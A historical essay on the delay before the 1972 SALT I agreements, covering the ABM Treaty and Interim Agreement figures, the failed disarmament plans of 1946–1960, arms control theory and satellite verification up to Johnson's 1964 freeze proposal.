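# Why the superpowers did not limit their strategic nuclear forces until 1972

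## What the 1972 agreements limited, and the weapons behind them

On 26 May 1972, nearly 27 years after the first atomic bombs fell on Japan, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defences that each country could build against the other's missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers each country had for its long-range nuclear missiles, and was to last five years. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which American and Soviet delegations had opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The talks and the two documents are together known as SALT I. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes the outcome as the first agreement in which the two countries accepted limits on their nuclear weapons systems.

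### The weapons

Strategic forces are the nuclear weapons that can reach the other superpower's homeland. In 1972 most of them were missiles. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from a launcher on land, usually an underground silo. The negotiators required its range to exceed the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 put at 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies from a tube in a submarine. Long-range bombers, the oldest of the three, carry bombs or short-range missiles to the target.

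A warhead is the nuclear explosive that a missile delivers, and a launcher is the silo or tube that fires the missile. The 1972 agreements limited the number of launchers. Satellite photographs can show a silo, but not how many warheads are in the nose of the missile inside.

Planners on both sides most feared a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. Their answer was assured retaliation, the ability to absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. Thick concrete silos and hidden submarines helped provide this ability. When both countries have assured retaliation, they live in mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither can prevent the other from destroying it.

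Two technologies of the 1960s unsettled this arrangement. One was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. If a country with 1,000 missiles lost 900 of them to a first strike, the attacker's defence might stop many of the remaining 100, even if it was far too thin to stop 1,000. The attacker could then hope to escape retaliation. A country facing such a defence therefore has a reason to build more missiles, which is why the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) treats offensive and defensive weapons as linked.

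The other technology was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target. MIRVs can overwhelm a defence. In a first strike, they also allow 100 missiles with three warheads each to threaten 300 silos, provided the warheads are accurate enough to hit them.

### The ABM Treaty

The first article of the treaty banned any defence of a country's whole territory, and any groundwork for one. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each country could still defend one area around its capital and another around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not become the start of a national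 defence.

Much of the rest of the treaty was meant to stop either country from preparing a larger defence under cover of the small one. Each side gave up ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither could build launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, or upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to shoot at ballistic missiles. Early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country, facing outward, where they would be of little use in guiding interceptors over the interior. Each country would check compliance with its own satellites, radars and listening posts (its "national technical means"), and each promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them.

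The treaty had no end date. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), led the American delegation. On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, he told the Soviet side that the United States could have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years.

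Neither country ever used its full allowance. In March 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Moscow had four complexes with 16 launchers each and that, as far as American intelligence knew, the Soviet Union had not started on a second site. He said the United States had nearly finished construction at one ICBM field, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and Congress had refused to pay for a defence of Washington. Seik (1973) circulated his testimony inside NATO in *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*. A protocol of 1974 cut the allowance to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept Moscow while the United States kept Grand Forks.

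### The Interim Agreement

The offensive half of the bargain was a freeze at existing levels. The text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under way. A protocol set ceilings for submarines and their launch tubes. The table gives the figures, with the overall totals from Moorer's testimony.

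| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, operational or under construction in May 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
| SLBM launchers before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers after full replacement | 710 | 950 |
| Modern ballistic missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| All ICBM and SLBM launchers, at most | 1,710 | 2,359 |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the ICBM row and the higher SLBM row because a country could add a submarine tube beyond its baseline only by dismantling an older launcher. The baseline was 656 tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. The United States could trade in 54 old ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union 209. The Soviet baseline was partly derived from the ceiling of 950, by subtracting the 209 old ICBM launchers and rounding the result. An American document from the last weeks of the talks, published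 by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the number of Soviet tubes somewhere between 708 and 752 and called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure".

Published figures for Soviet ICBMs differ, sometimes even from the same publisher. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, gives 1,607 in *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) and 1,618 on its summary page, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The treaty text does not resolve the difference because it gives no ICBM number for either country. It froze ICBMs at whatever level existed, and the Soviet delegation supplied no official count. The figure therefore rests on American intelligence.

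Four days before the signing, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers in operation and 91 under construction, a total of 1,618. A later CIA table, with projections for 1975 and 1976, reports that this total included 11 "special purpose" silos that probably served for command and control. Subtracting them gives 1,607, which is very likely where the lower figure comes from. The Soviet Union went on to build more silos of this type, which caused some alarm in Washington. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the American government dropped the question in early 1977 after concluding that the silos were being used as launch control facilities. American officials therefore worked with 1,618 in 1972, but 1,607 is probably the better count of silos that held or would hold missiles.

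### What the freeze left out

The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers, in which the United States had a large lead. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (October 1972) estimated that the Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers, including 50 tankers.

It did not limit warheads either. A silo counted the same whether its missile carried one warhead or several MIRVs, and each country could replace single-warhead missiles with MIRVed ones without breaking any rule. By Moorer's figures, 550 of the 1,710 American launchers already held, or were being converted to hold, the Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles that carried MIRVs, whereas he had no conclusive evidence of an operational Soviet MIRV. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office presents the unequal launcher ceilings as compensation for American advantages in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. That is a fair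 account of the balance in 1972, but the balance could shift, since Soviet missiles were larger and, as Moorer warned the senators, could in time carry many warheads.

The agreement also left out American aircraft based in Europe and Asia or on carriers nearby. Some could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet delegation wanted to count any weapon that could hit the other country. The Americans replied that these aircraft protected allies against Soviet medium-range weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and that the talks should cover only intercontinental systems. The two sides also disagreed over British and French missile submarines, and each put its position in writing. The Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if America's allies did, and Smith twice rejected the claim.

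The agreement did not limit mobile ICBMs either, and its limits on the quality of missiles were loose. It forbade converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two delegations never agreed on what a heavy ICBM was. They did agree that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. A silo that becomes 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has about 52 per cent more volume, though Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, maintained that the allowance applied to one dimension only. The Soviet Union soon began to replace its SS-11 missile, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objected strongly, but the State Department, replying to such critics, found that the new missile broke no provision of the agreement.

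### Why so late?

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed nuclear accords before 1972. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. In 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct communications link for use in a crisis, and joined Britain in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though underground tests continued. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race. One 1971 accord dealt with weapons on the seabed and another with accidental war.

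Some of these commitments have lasted, but they concerned places where neither superpower kept its main forces, the conduct of nuclear tests, or the nuclear ambitions of other states. None of them stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building more missiles. By May 1972 the two countries together had built or begun more than 4,000 ICBM and SLBM launchers. The limits they accepted that year, thirteen years after they agreed about Antarctica, left most of the existing weapons in place.

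The delay has several possible explanations. Through the 1950s both governments included strategic weapons in plans for general and complete disarmament, and when those plans failed, no plan remained for limiting missiles and bombers alone. Verification may also have been an obstacle, since before satellites could photograph silos any limit seemed to require inspectors on Soviet soil. Another possible reason is the lack of rough parity, meaning strategic forces close enough in overall size that neither side expects a usable advantage. The Soviet Union was far behind in the early 1960s, and a freeze would have fixed its inferiority in place. Missile defence may have been a further obstacle, because both countries wanted to build it and each had to be willing to give it up. Politics and accident may also have mattered. President Lyndon Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that talks would begin,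 but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later put them off. Nixon succeeded him in January 1969 and later made an opening to China, and the United States was fighting in Vietnam throughout. Finally, weapons programmes had powerful backers at home. The CIA's estimate of October 1972 describes Soviet programmes as gathering a momentum of their own unless some political authority checked them.

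## Disarmament plans that failed, 1946–1960

The first American and Soviet proposals on nuclear weapons went much further than the agreements of 1972. Each government offered to abolish the weapons, but they spent the next fourteen years arguing over the order of the steps. American negotiators wanted inspectors working inside the Soviet Union before the United States gave up any bombs. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban, and at first also the destruction of all existing bombs, before they opened their country to inspection.

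### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the following month, with twelve members. That spring, a committee in Washington led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked on the American proposal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the committee's report. They believed inspection alone would fail, since the same uranium can feed a power station or a bomb programme and an inspector can only guess which a government intends. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous part of the industry, from the mines onward. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would hold all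 of them if the arrangement collapsed.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote it. He left most mining and refining to private industry and added severe penalties. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about governing artificial intelligence, attributes some of this to vanity, as Baruch had refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's report.

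Baruch addressed the commission on 14 June 1946. Under his plan, as given in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), governments would first agree on a charter that fixed the stages of the transition. One of the new authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring the supplies under its control, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. The authority would manage every plant that produced dangerous quantities of fissionable material, the explosive part of a bomb, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Research reactors and some power production would stay in national hands, under licence and inspection. Baruch argued that this division made inspection easier, because an inspector who found a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would need no further proof of a violation.

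Baruch then listed five offences to be punished, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five great powers agreed, and Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Council would give it the time it needed.

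Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would act only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. It would then stop making atomic bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch set no date for these steps and made them subject to American constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a say.

### Gromyko's answer

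Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention, which he read out in full. Countries that signed it would promise never to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy all stocks within three months of its entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws.

Gromyko also proposed two committees, according to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent to Canberra the same day. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including technological processes, methods of industrial production and the location of raw materials. The other would study how to police the ban and what sanctions to apply. The Soviet Union would thus have learned a good deal about American industry from the first committee while the second was still discussing how to check compliance.

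Gromyko wanted the Security Council to supervise everything with its veto intact. In July 1946 he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee of control, according to a contemporary New Zealand newspaper (*Atomic Energy*, Papers Past). Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue, inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that other countries could not arm themselves (*Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, American Foreign Relations).

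### Who was exposed at each step

If the Americans had accepted Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have had no bombs three months after the convention took effect, and nobody would have been checking whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and a few bombs hidden in the Soviet Union could have become the only ones in the world. The United States was also demobilising its army quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, gives this as the reason Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

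The order of steps in Baruch's plan put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, because it would have had to reveal its raw materials at the start, when the United States had given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made this objection in July 1946. As Zaidi and Dafoe quote him, the Russians held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. Washington was asking them to show both before it decided whether to go on with the game. If the United States had then walked out halfway through, it would have kept its bombs and factories, but the Soviet Union would already have revealed where its uranium deposits were.

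Such a map could also have been used to choose targets. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot published a book urging Washington to threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman never adopted such a policy, but Soviet leaders had some reason to treat secrecy as a defence. They also doubted that any international authority would be neutral. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought it would probably be American in practice.

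Giving up a few bombs for each set of sites opened to inspection would have been difficult, because secrecy cannot be divided as neatly as a stockpile. Once inspectors have found the main plants, the side that hid them has little left to trade. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue more generally that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one state may reveal so much that it endangers the other. This problem was especially severe in 1946, because one state had the bomb and the other was trying to build it in secret.

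The delegates instead spent much of their time on the veto, which mattered less. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, and no Security Council vote could stop them. By then Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

### The vote of December 1946

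The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables from Soviet archives between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York that autumn for the General Assembly. On 12 October Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In a speech on 29 October, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. On 7 November he reported to Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for not addressing international control, and he suggested adding a call for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the addition two days later.

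The concession did not settle who would inspect what, or when, and a veto in the Security Council could have blocked the inspectors' work. On 30 December the commission approved its report, which contained the essentials of Baruch's plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The record of the UN Security Council shows that the commission's chairman sent the report to the Council on the 31st, which is probably why some accounts place the vote there or give that date. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, and the plan went no further. Truman, accepting Baruch's resignation, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". A Soviet diplomat could have read the vote as proof that the United States would win most votes in any body that the UN set up.

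Historians disagree about how much either government wanted an agreement. The consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report seem to have believed in it, and the United States did propose a plan for giving up its monopoly on the bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, arguing that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy. Baruch's conduct is also consistent with a less cynical reading, that he wanted a treaty as long as the United States did not have to make any substantial compromise.

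The case that the proposals were propaganda is stronger on the Soviet side. Stalin was already building his own bomb, and the cables show that he and Molotov added international control to their proposals after complaints that the omission looked bad. Holloway thinks they followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

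The two readings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a leader who expects a refusal loses nothing by offering terms that favour his own side, as both sides did. Yet even if both had been sincere, they would still have had to settle who went first. According to a Times Higher Education review of their book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko hesitate to call the failure inevitable but find enormous obstacles to a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the talks would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. They list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces as one of several changes that might have made a bargain possible, since it would have let the two countries give up similar things at the same time. The others include Stalin's early death and a milder rivalry in Europe and Asia.

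### The same quarrel with two nuclear powers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and began to build a stockpile, but its proposals changed little. Gromyko had told the Security Council in March 1947 that the United States must destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. An American government chronology, published online by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, describes his 1946 plan as essentially the Soviet position for years afterwards. The same chronology records that in November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that all countries disclose their armed forces and weapons in stages, with each stage verified. The Soviet Union rejected this within two weeks and again asked for a convention banning atomic weapons.

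The 1951 proposal changed the talks by putting atomic bombs and ordinary armies into a single negotiation. Western governments relied on American bombs to offset the large Soviet army, so they would not discuss one without the other. The UN merged its two disarmament bodies in 1952, and from 1954 a subcommittee of five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada) did most of the negotiating in London.

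On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation surprised the subcommittee by accepting a good part of the Western position. It agreed to manpower ceilings close to those Britain and France had suggested, 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It also adopted a British and French formula under which the ban on nuclear weapons would take effect only after countries had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. International inspectors would staff posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could spot an army massing for an attack. The proposal also called for an end to nuclear tests and the closure of foreign bases, on which the American bomber force depended.

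In one passage of their text, the Soviets admitted that a government could evade international control and make nuclear weapons in secret, even after signing an agreement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1946 inspectors might have traced nearly all the fissionable material in the world. By 1955 each country had years of production to account for, and an error of a few per cent could have concealed enough bombs to destroy many cities.

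As a result, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told the subcommittee on 6 September 1955 that the United States was placing a reservation on all the positions it had taken before that summer. In practice, it stopped supporting the manpower ceilings and the goal of complete nuclear prohibition just as the Soviet Union had moved towards them.

Critics of American policy have treated this as evidence that Washington favored disarmament only while Moscow refused it. The timing supports them, but the technical objection was real, and the Soviet government had conceded it in its own proposal. Soviet motives were mixed too. The offer came within days of West Germany's entry into NATO, which Moscow had tried hard to prevent, and the prospect of general disarmament might have weakened Western support for a new German army. But Soviet leaders also signed a treaty that week to withdraw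 their troops from Austria, and in August they announced a cut of 640,000 men in their forces. They could accept some of what they were offering and may well have wanted it.

### Open Skies and the surprise-attack conference

Eisenhower had already turned from disarmament to inspection alone. At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, would not have required either side to give up weapons. It was meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare, since bombers and troops take time to assemble and show up in photographs.

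The Open Skies plan would have given the United States more new information than the Soviet Union. A Soviet attaché in Washington could already buy good maps of American cities and read about new air bases in the newspapers. The Americans had little idea where many Soviet bases and factories were, which their bomber crews needed to know. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Communist Party's first secretary, told Eisenhower at Geneva that the plan amounted to espionage. Eisenhower had already approved another way to get the pictures in November 1954, the U-2, a spy plane built to fly above Soviet air defences. It began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956, and satellites later did the same work.

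In November 1956 Khrushchev's government offered to allow some aerial photography, over a strip of Europe reaching 800 kilometres to each side of the line between the two alliances. From the border between the two Germanys, the strip would have extended east roughly to the Soviet frontier, so flights would have exposed Warsaw Pact and NATO forces in central Europe but left nearly all of the Soviet Union closed.

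Long-range missiles made surprise attack more frightening. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. A missile could travel between the two countries in about half an hour. In November 1958 ten countries, five from each side, sent experts to Geneva to study measures against surprise attack. The Western experts came to discuss technical matters, such as what observers would have to see, and with what instruments, to know that an attack was coming. The Soviet side also proposed political steps, including a reduction of foreign troops in Europe and the removal of nuclear weapons from both German states. Neither side would work from the other's agenda. The conference broke up on 18 December after almost six weeks and never met again.

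The two sides had disagreed about inspection since 1946. Western governments thought it was useful even without disarmament because it reduced the chance of a sudden war. The Soviet government thought that inspection without disarmament would reveal targets to the other side and give the Soviet Union nothing in return. This objection made military sense, because a country with few long-range missiles and bombers depends on the enemy not knowing where they are, and observers posted to prevent a surprise attack could also help to plan one.

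### General and complete disarmament

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959, Khrushchev proposed that all countries abolish their armed forces within four years, keeping only police or militia for internal order. States would first reduce their conventional forces, to 1.7 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. In the second stage, they would disband their remaining forces and close all foreign bases. In the third, they would destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles. Inspectors would have powers to match each stage, and they would get full access when disarmament was complete and no one had any military secrets to protect.

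This Soviet plan left nuclear weapons until last, whereas Gromyko's 1946 proposal would have eliminated them first. The Soviet Union now had its own nuclear weapons and benefited from keeping them until the end. Western governments would have had to close their bases around the Soviet Union and bring their troops home from Europe before anyone could inspect the country freely. A state that hid some bombs through the last stage would still have had them after the others had disarmed.

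The General Assembly endorsed general and complete disarmament as a goal that November, without a dissenting vote. Khrushchev wanted a cheaper army, although many Western officials dismissed his speech as theatre, since no government was about to abolish its army in four years. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by a further 1.2 million men, about a third, and would rely more on missiles. The cut shows that he was serious about spending less on soldiers, but it is much weaker evidence that he was willing to give up the missiles that were to replace them.

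A plan of this kind also had a drawback that neither government dwelt on at the time. Each stage made sense only if the later ones followed, so a country that expected the third stage to fail had good reason not to begin the first.

Ten countries, again five from each side, began disarmament talks in Geneva on 15 March 1960. The Western delegations wanted to set up an international control body early and to study how inspectors could verify each measure before agreeing on cuts. The Eastern delegations brought Khrushchev's plan. They would let inspectors watch countries destroy weapons but not count the weapons that remained. American negotiators objected that this proved very little. An inspector who watched a country destroy 100 missiles would not know whether it had 10 left or 500.

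Both sides found new reasons for suspicion in the following weeks. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory, and a summit in Paris collapsed over the incident later that month. On 2 June the Soviet government revised its plan, moving the destruction of missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, and the closing of foreign bases, to the first stage. The plan now began with the areas in which the United States was strongest. The American delegation prepared a counter-proposal and was about to present it on 27 June when the five Eastern delegations walked out, and the committee did not meet again.

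## Limits that satellites could check, and the freeze Moscow refused, 1958–1964

By the time the Eastern delegations walked out of the Geneva talks in June 1960, a number of American and British scholars had given up on abolition as a goal for negotiators. They assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and asked how two hostile governments could make their use less likely. They called this arms control, to distinguish it from disarmament.

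Donald Brennan, an American mathematician, brought many of them together in the autumn 1960 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The following year Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which became the best-known statement of the idea. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive if it came, or cheaper to prepare for. It could be an unwritten understanding, or an agreement that left both countries with as many weapons as before.

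Schelling and Halperin worried most about surprise attack, the problem that had brought experts to Geneva in 1958. If both countries keep their missiles on open launch pads, one nearby bomb can wreck them. In a crisis, each government knows that whoever fires first will destroy the other's missiles, and that the other government knows this too. Either might attack only because it expected an attack. If both countries are sure they could retaliate after an attack, each can safely wait. Schelling and Halperin therefore cared more about whether a force could survive an attack than about its size.

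Cheating also brings less advantage when a treaty allows large forces. Suppose that an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If a treaty leaves each country 20 silos, a government that secretly doubles its force can fire two missiles at each silo and expect only five to survive. If the treaty leaves each country 1,000 silos, the government would need more than 7,000 missiles to leave only five silos intact, and would have to hide more than 6,000 of them. An undercount that would have ruined any disarmament plan of the 1950s would hardly matter under such a treaty.

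Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, was more interested in the politics. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) he argued that weapons follow from conflicts between states more than they cause them, and he doubted that a world without weapons would be any safer. People who still wanted abolition thought this complacent, since it meant living indefinitely with weapons that could kill hundreds of millions. The theory also depended on each side having a force that could survive an attack, and the Soviet Union did not have one in 1961.

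### Negotiating without inspectors

Governments took up the new aim but formally kept the old one. A joint American and Soviet statement of 1961 kept general and complete disarmament as the final goal but allowed for partial measures, according to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), written around the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency and since declassified. In 1962 both governments submitted full disarmament plans to a new eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. The American plan cut nuclear missiles, bombers and other major weapons by equal percentages at each stage. The Soviet plan, as in June 1960, began with delivery vehicles and foreign bases, and Soviet negotiators still refused to let inspectors search for hidden weapons.

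That September Gromyko, by then foreign minister, changed the Soviet plan so that each superpower could keep a limited number of ICBMs and defensive missiles until the end of the second stage. In 1963 he extended the period. He never said how many missiles each side could keep, but Moscow had accepted in principle that the two countries might keep small deterrent forces while they disarmed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*, William Foster, the first director of ACDA, told other officials in July 1963 that this was a substantial change and that the Americans had tried at every opportunity to get the Soviets to elaborate.

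The two governments made more progress when they dropped whatever they could not check by themselves. Western negotiators had wanted an international control system for a ban on nuclear tests, but in August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a ban without one, limited to the kinds of test that each country could detect with its own instruments. Underground tests were harder to check because some looked like earthquakes. By April 1963 the Western governments wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow at most three. He then accepted the limited ban, which left out underground tests, and the three governments signed it that August as the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

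### What the satellites could see

American satellites made it possible to do the same with missiles. In August 1960, three and a half months after the Soviet Union shot down the U-2, a satellite of the secret CORONA programme ejected a capsule of exposed film, and an American aircraft caught it by its parachute over the Pacific. That flight photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The early pictures showed little smaller than about 12 metres across, but the cameras improved quickly.

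The photographs changed the American view of Soviet strength. Since the late 1950s politicians and some intelligence officers had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 operational ICBM launchers. On 21 September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true figure was lower still. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a public speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Soviet leaders therefore knew that Washington had discovered their weakness.

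Analysts could count silos in satellite photographs because builders need a year or more to dig one and leave roads, fences and heaps of earth around the hole. Submarines spend months at a quayside after launching, with their missile hatches visible on deck. The radars needed for a national missile defence are the size of large buildings and take years to finish. Satellite cameras could not see inside buildings or missiles, so they could not show how many missiles a factory had made, how many lay in a warehouse, or what was inside a missile's nose.

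Negotiators therefore came to count launchers, which was a reasonable measure as long as each missile carried one warhead. A country with 1,000 silos and 2,000 spare missiles could fire only 1,000 missiles at once, and it would have had to reload its silos under attack to fire the rest.

Each government had to accept being photographed by the other's satellites before it could sign any agreement that depended on satellite photographs. Sputnik had crossed the United States in 1957 without permission, and Washington had not protested. It had little reason to object to Soviet photographs of an open country. The Soviet government at first objected strongly to satellite photography. In 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare spying from satellites illegal, although it had begun to launch photographic satellites of its own that spring. It dropped the demand in the autumn of 1963. According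 to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Moscow also retreated in the talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. It had wanted to prohibit all military activities in space, but it settled for a General Assembly resolution of 17 October 1963 that dealt only with weapons of mass destruction. Shortly before the test-ban talks in the summer of 1963, Khrushchev had remarked to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that both sides could now photograph each other from satellites.

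This acceptance was not put in writing until 1972. The American government did not officially acknowledge its reconnaissance satellites until 1978, so its diplomats could not tell the Geneva committee how much the United States could count with them.

### Johnson's proposal

When Johnson became president in November 1963, ACDA was trying to win approval for a 30 per cent cut in nuclear delivery vehicles, separate from any cut in armies. It failed, but the discussion produced the idea of a freeze. On 14 January 1964 McGeorge Bundy sent the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, a list of sixteen possible proposals (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*). Someone wrote "emphasis" by hand beside the freeze on producing strategic delivery systems, and "No" beside a halt to all arms production.

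A week later Johnson proposed to the Geneva committee that the two countries explore a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of their strategic offensive and defensive vehicles. In public, he spoke of freezing the "numbers and kinds" of planes and missiles. The proposal was broader than the 1972 agreements. It covered bombers, which the Interim Agreement left out, would have stopped each country from replacing its missiles with better ones, and combined offensive and defensive weapons in a single measure. It did not cover shorter-range missiles.

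Officials spent the next six months working out how to check such a freeze, mainly in the Committee of Principals, which brought together the heads of the agencies concerned with arms control. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*, the committee approved a verification paper in mid-1964 but left four questions open: what controls to place on launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, which ABM systems to include, and whether inspectors making spot checks would also need aerial surveillance. The paper listed missile parts whose manufacture the freeze would control. After General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the Chiefs' views, the committee decided not to add guidance systems or re-entry vehicles to the list.

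Satellites did not solve the problem of verifying this freeze, because controls on manufacture need inspectors inside factories. Bundy had already suggested in his memorandum that American surveillance might be enough to check a reduction in strategic weapons or a promise not to deploy missile defences. He did not make the same exception for the freeze on production, so it would have needed the usual inspection.

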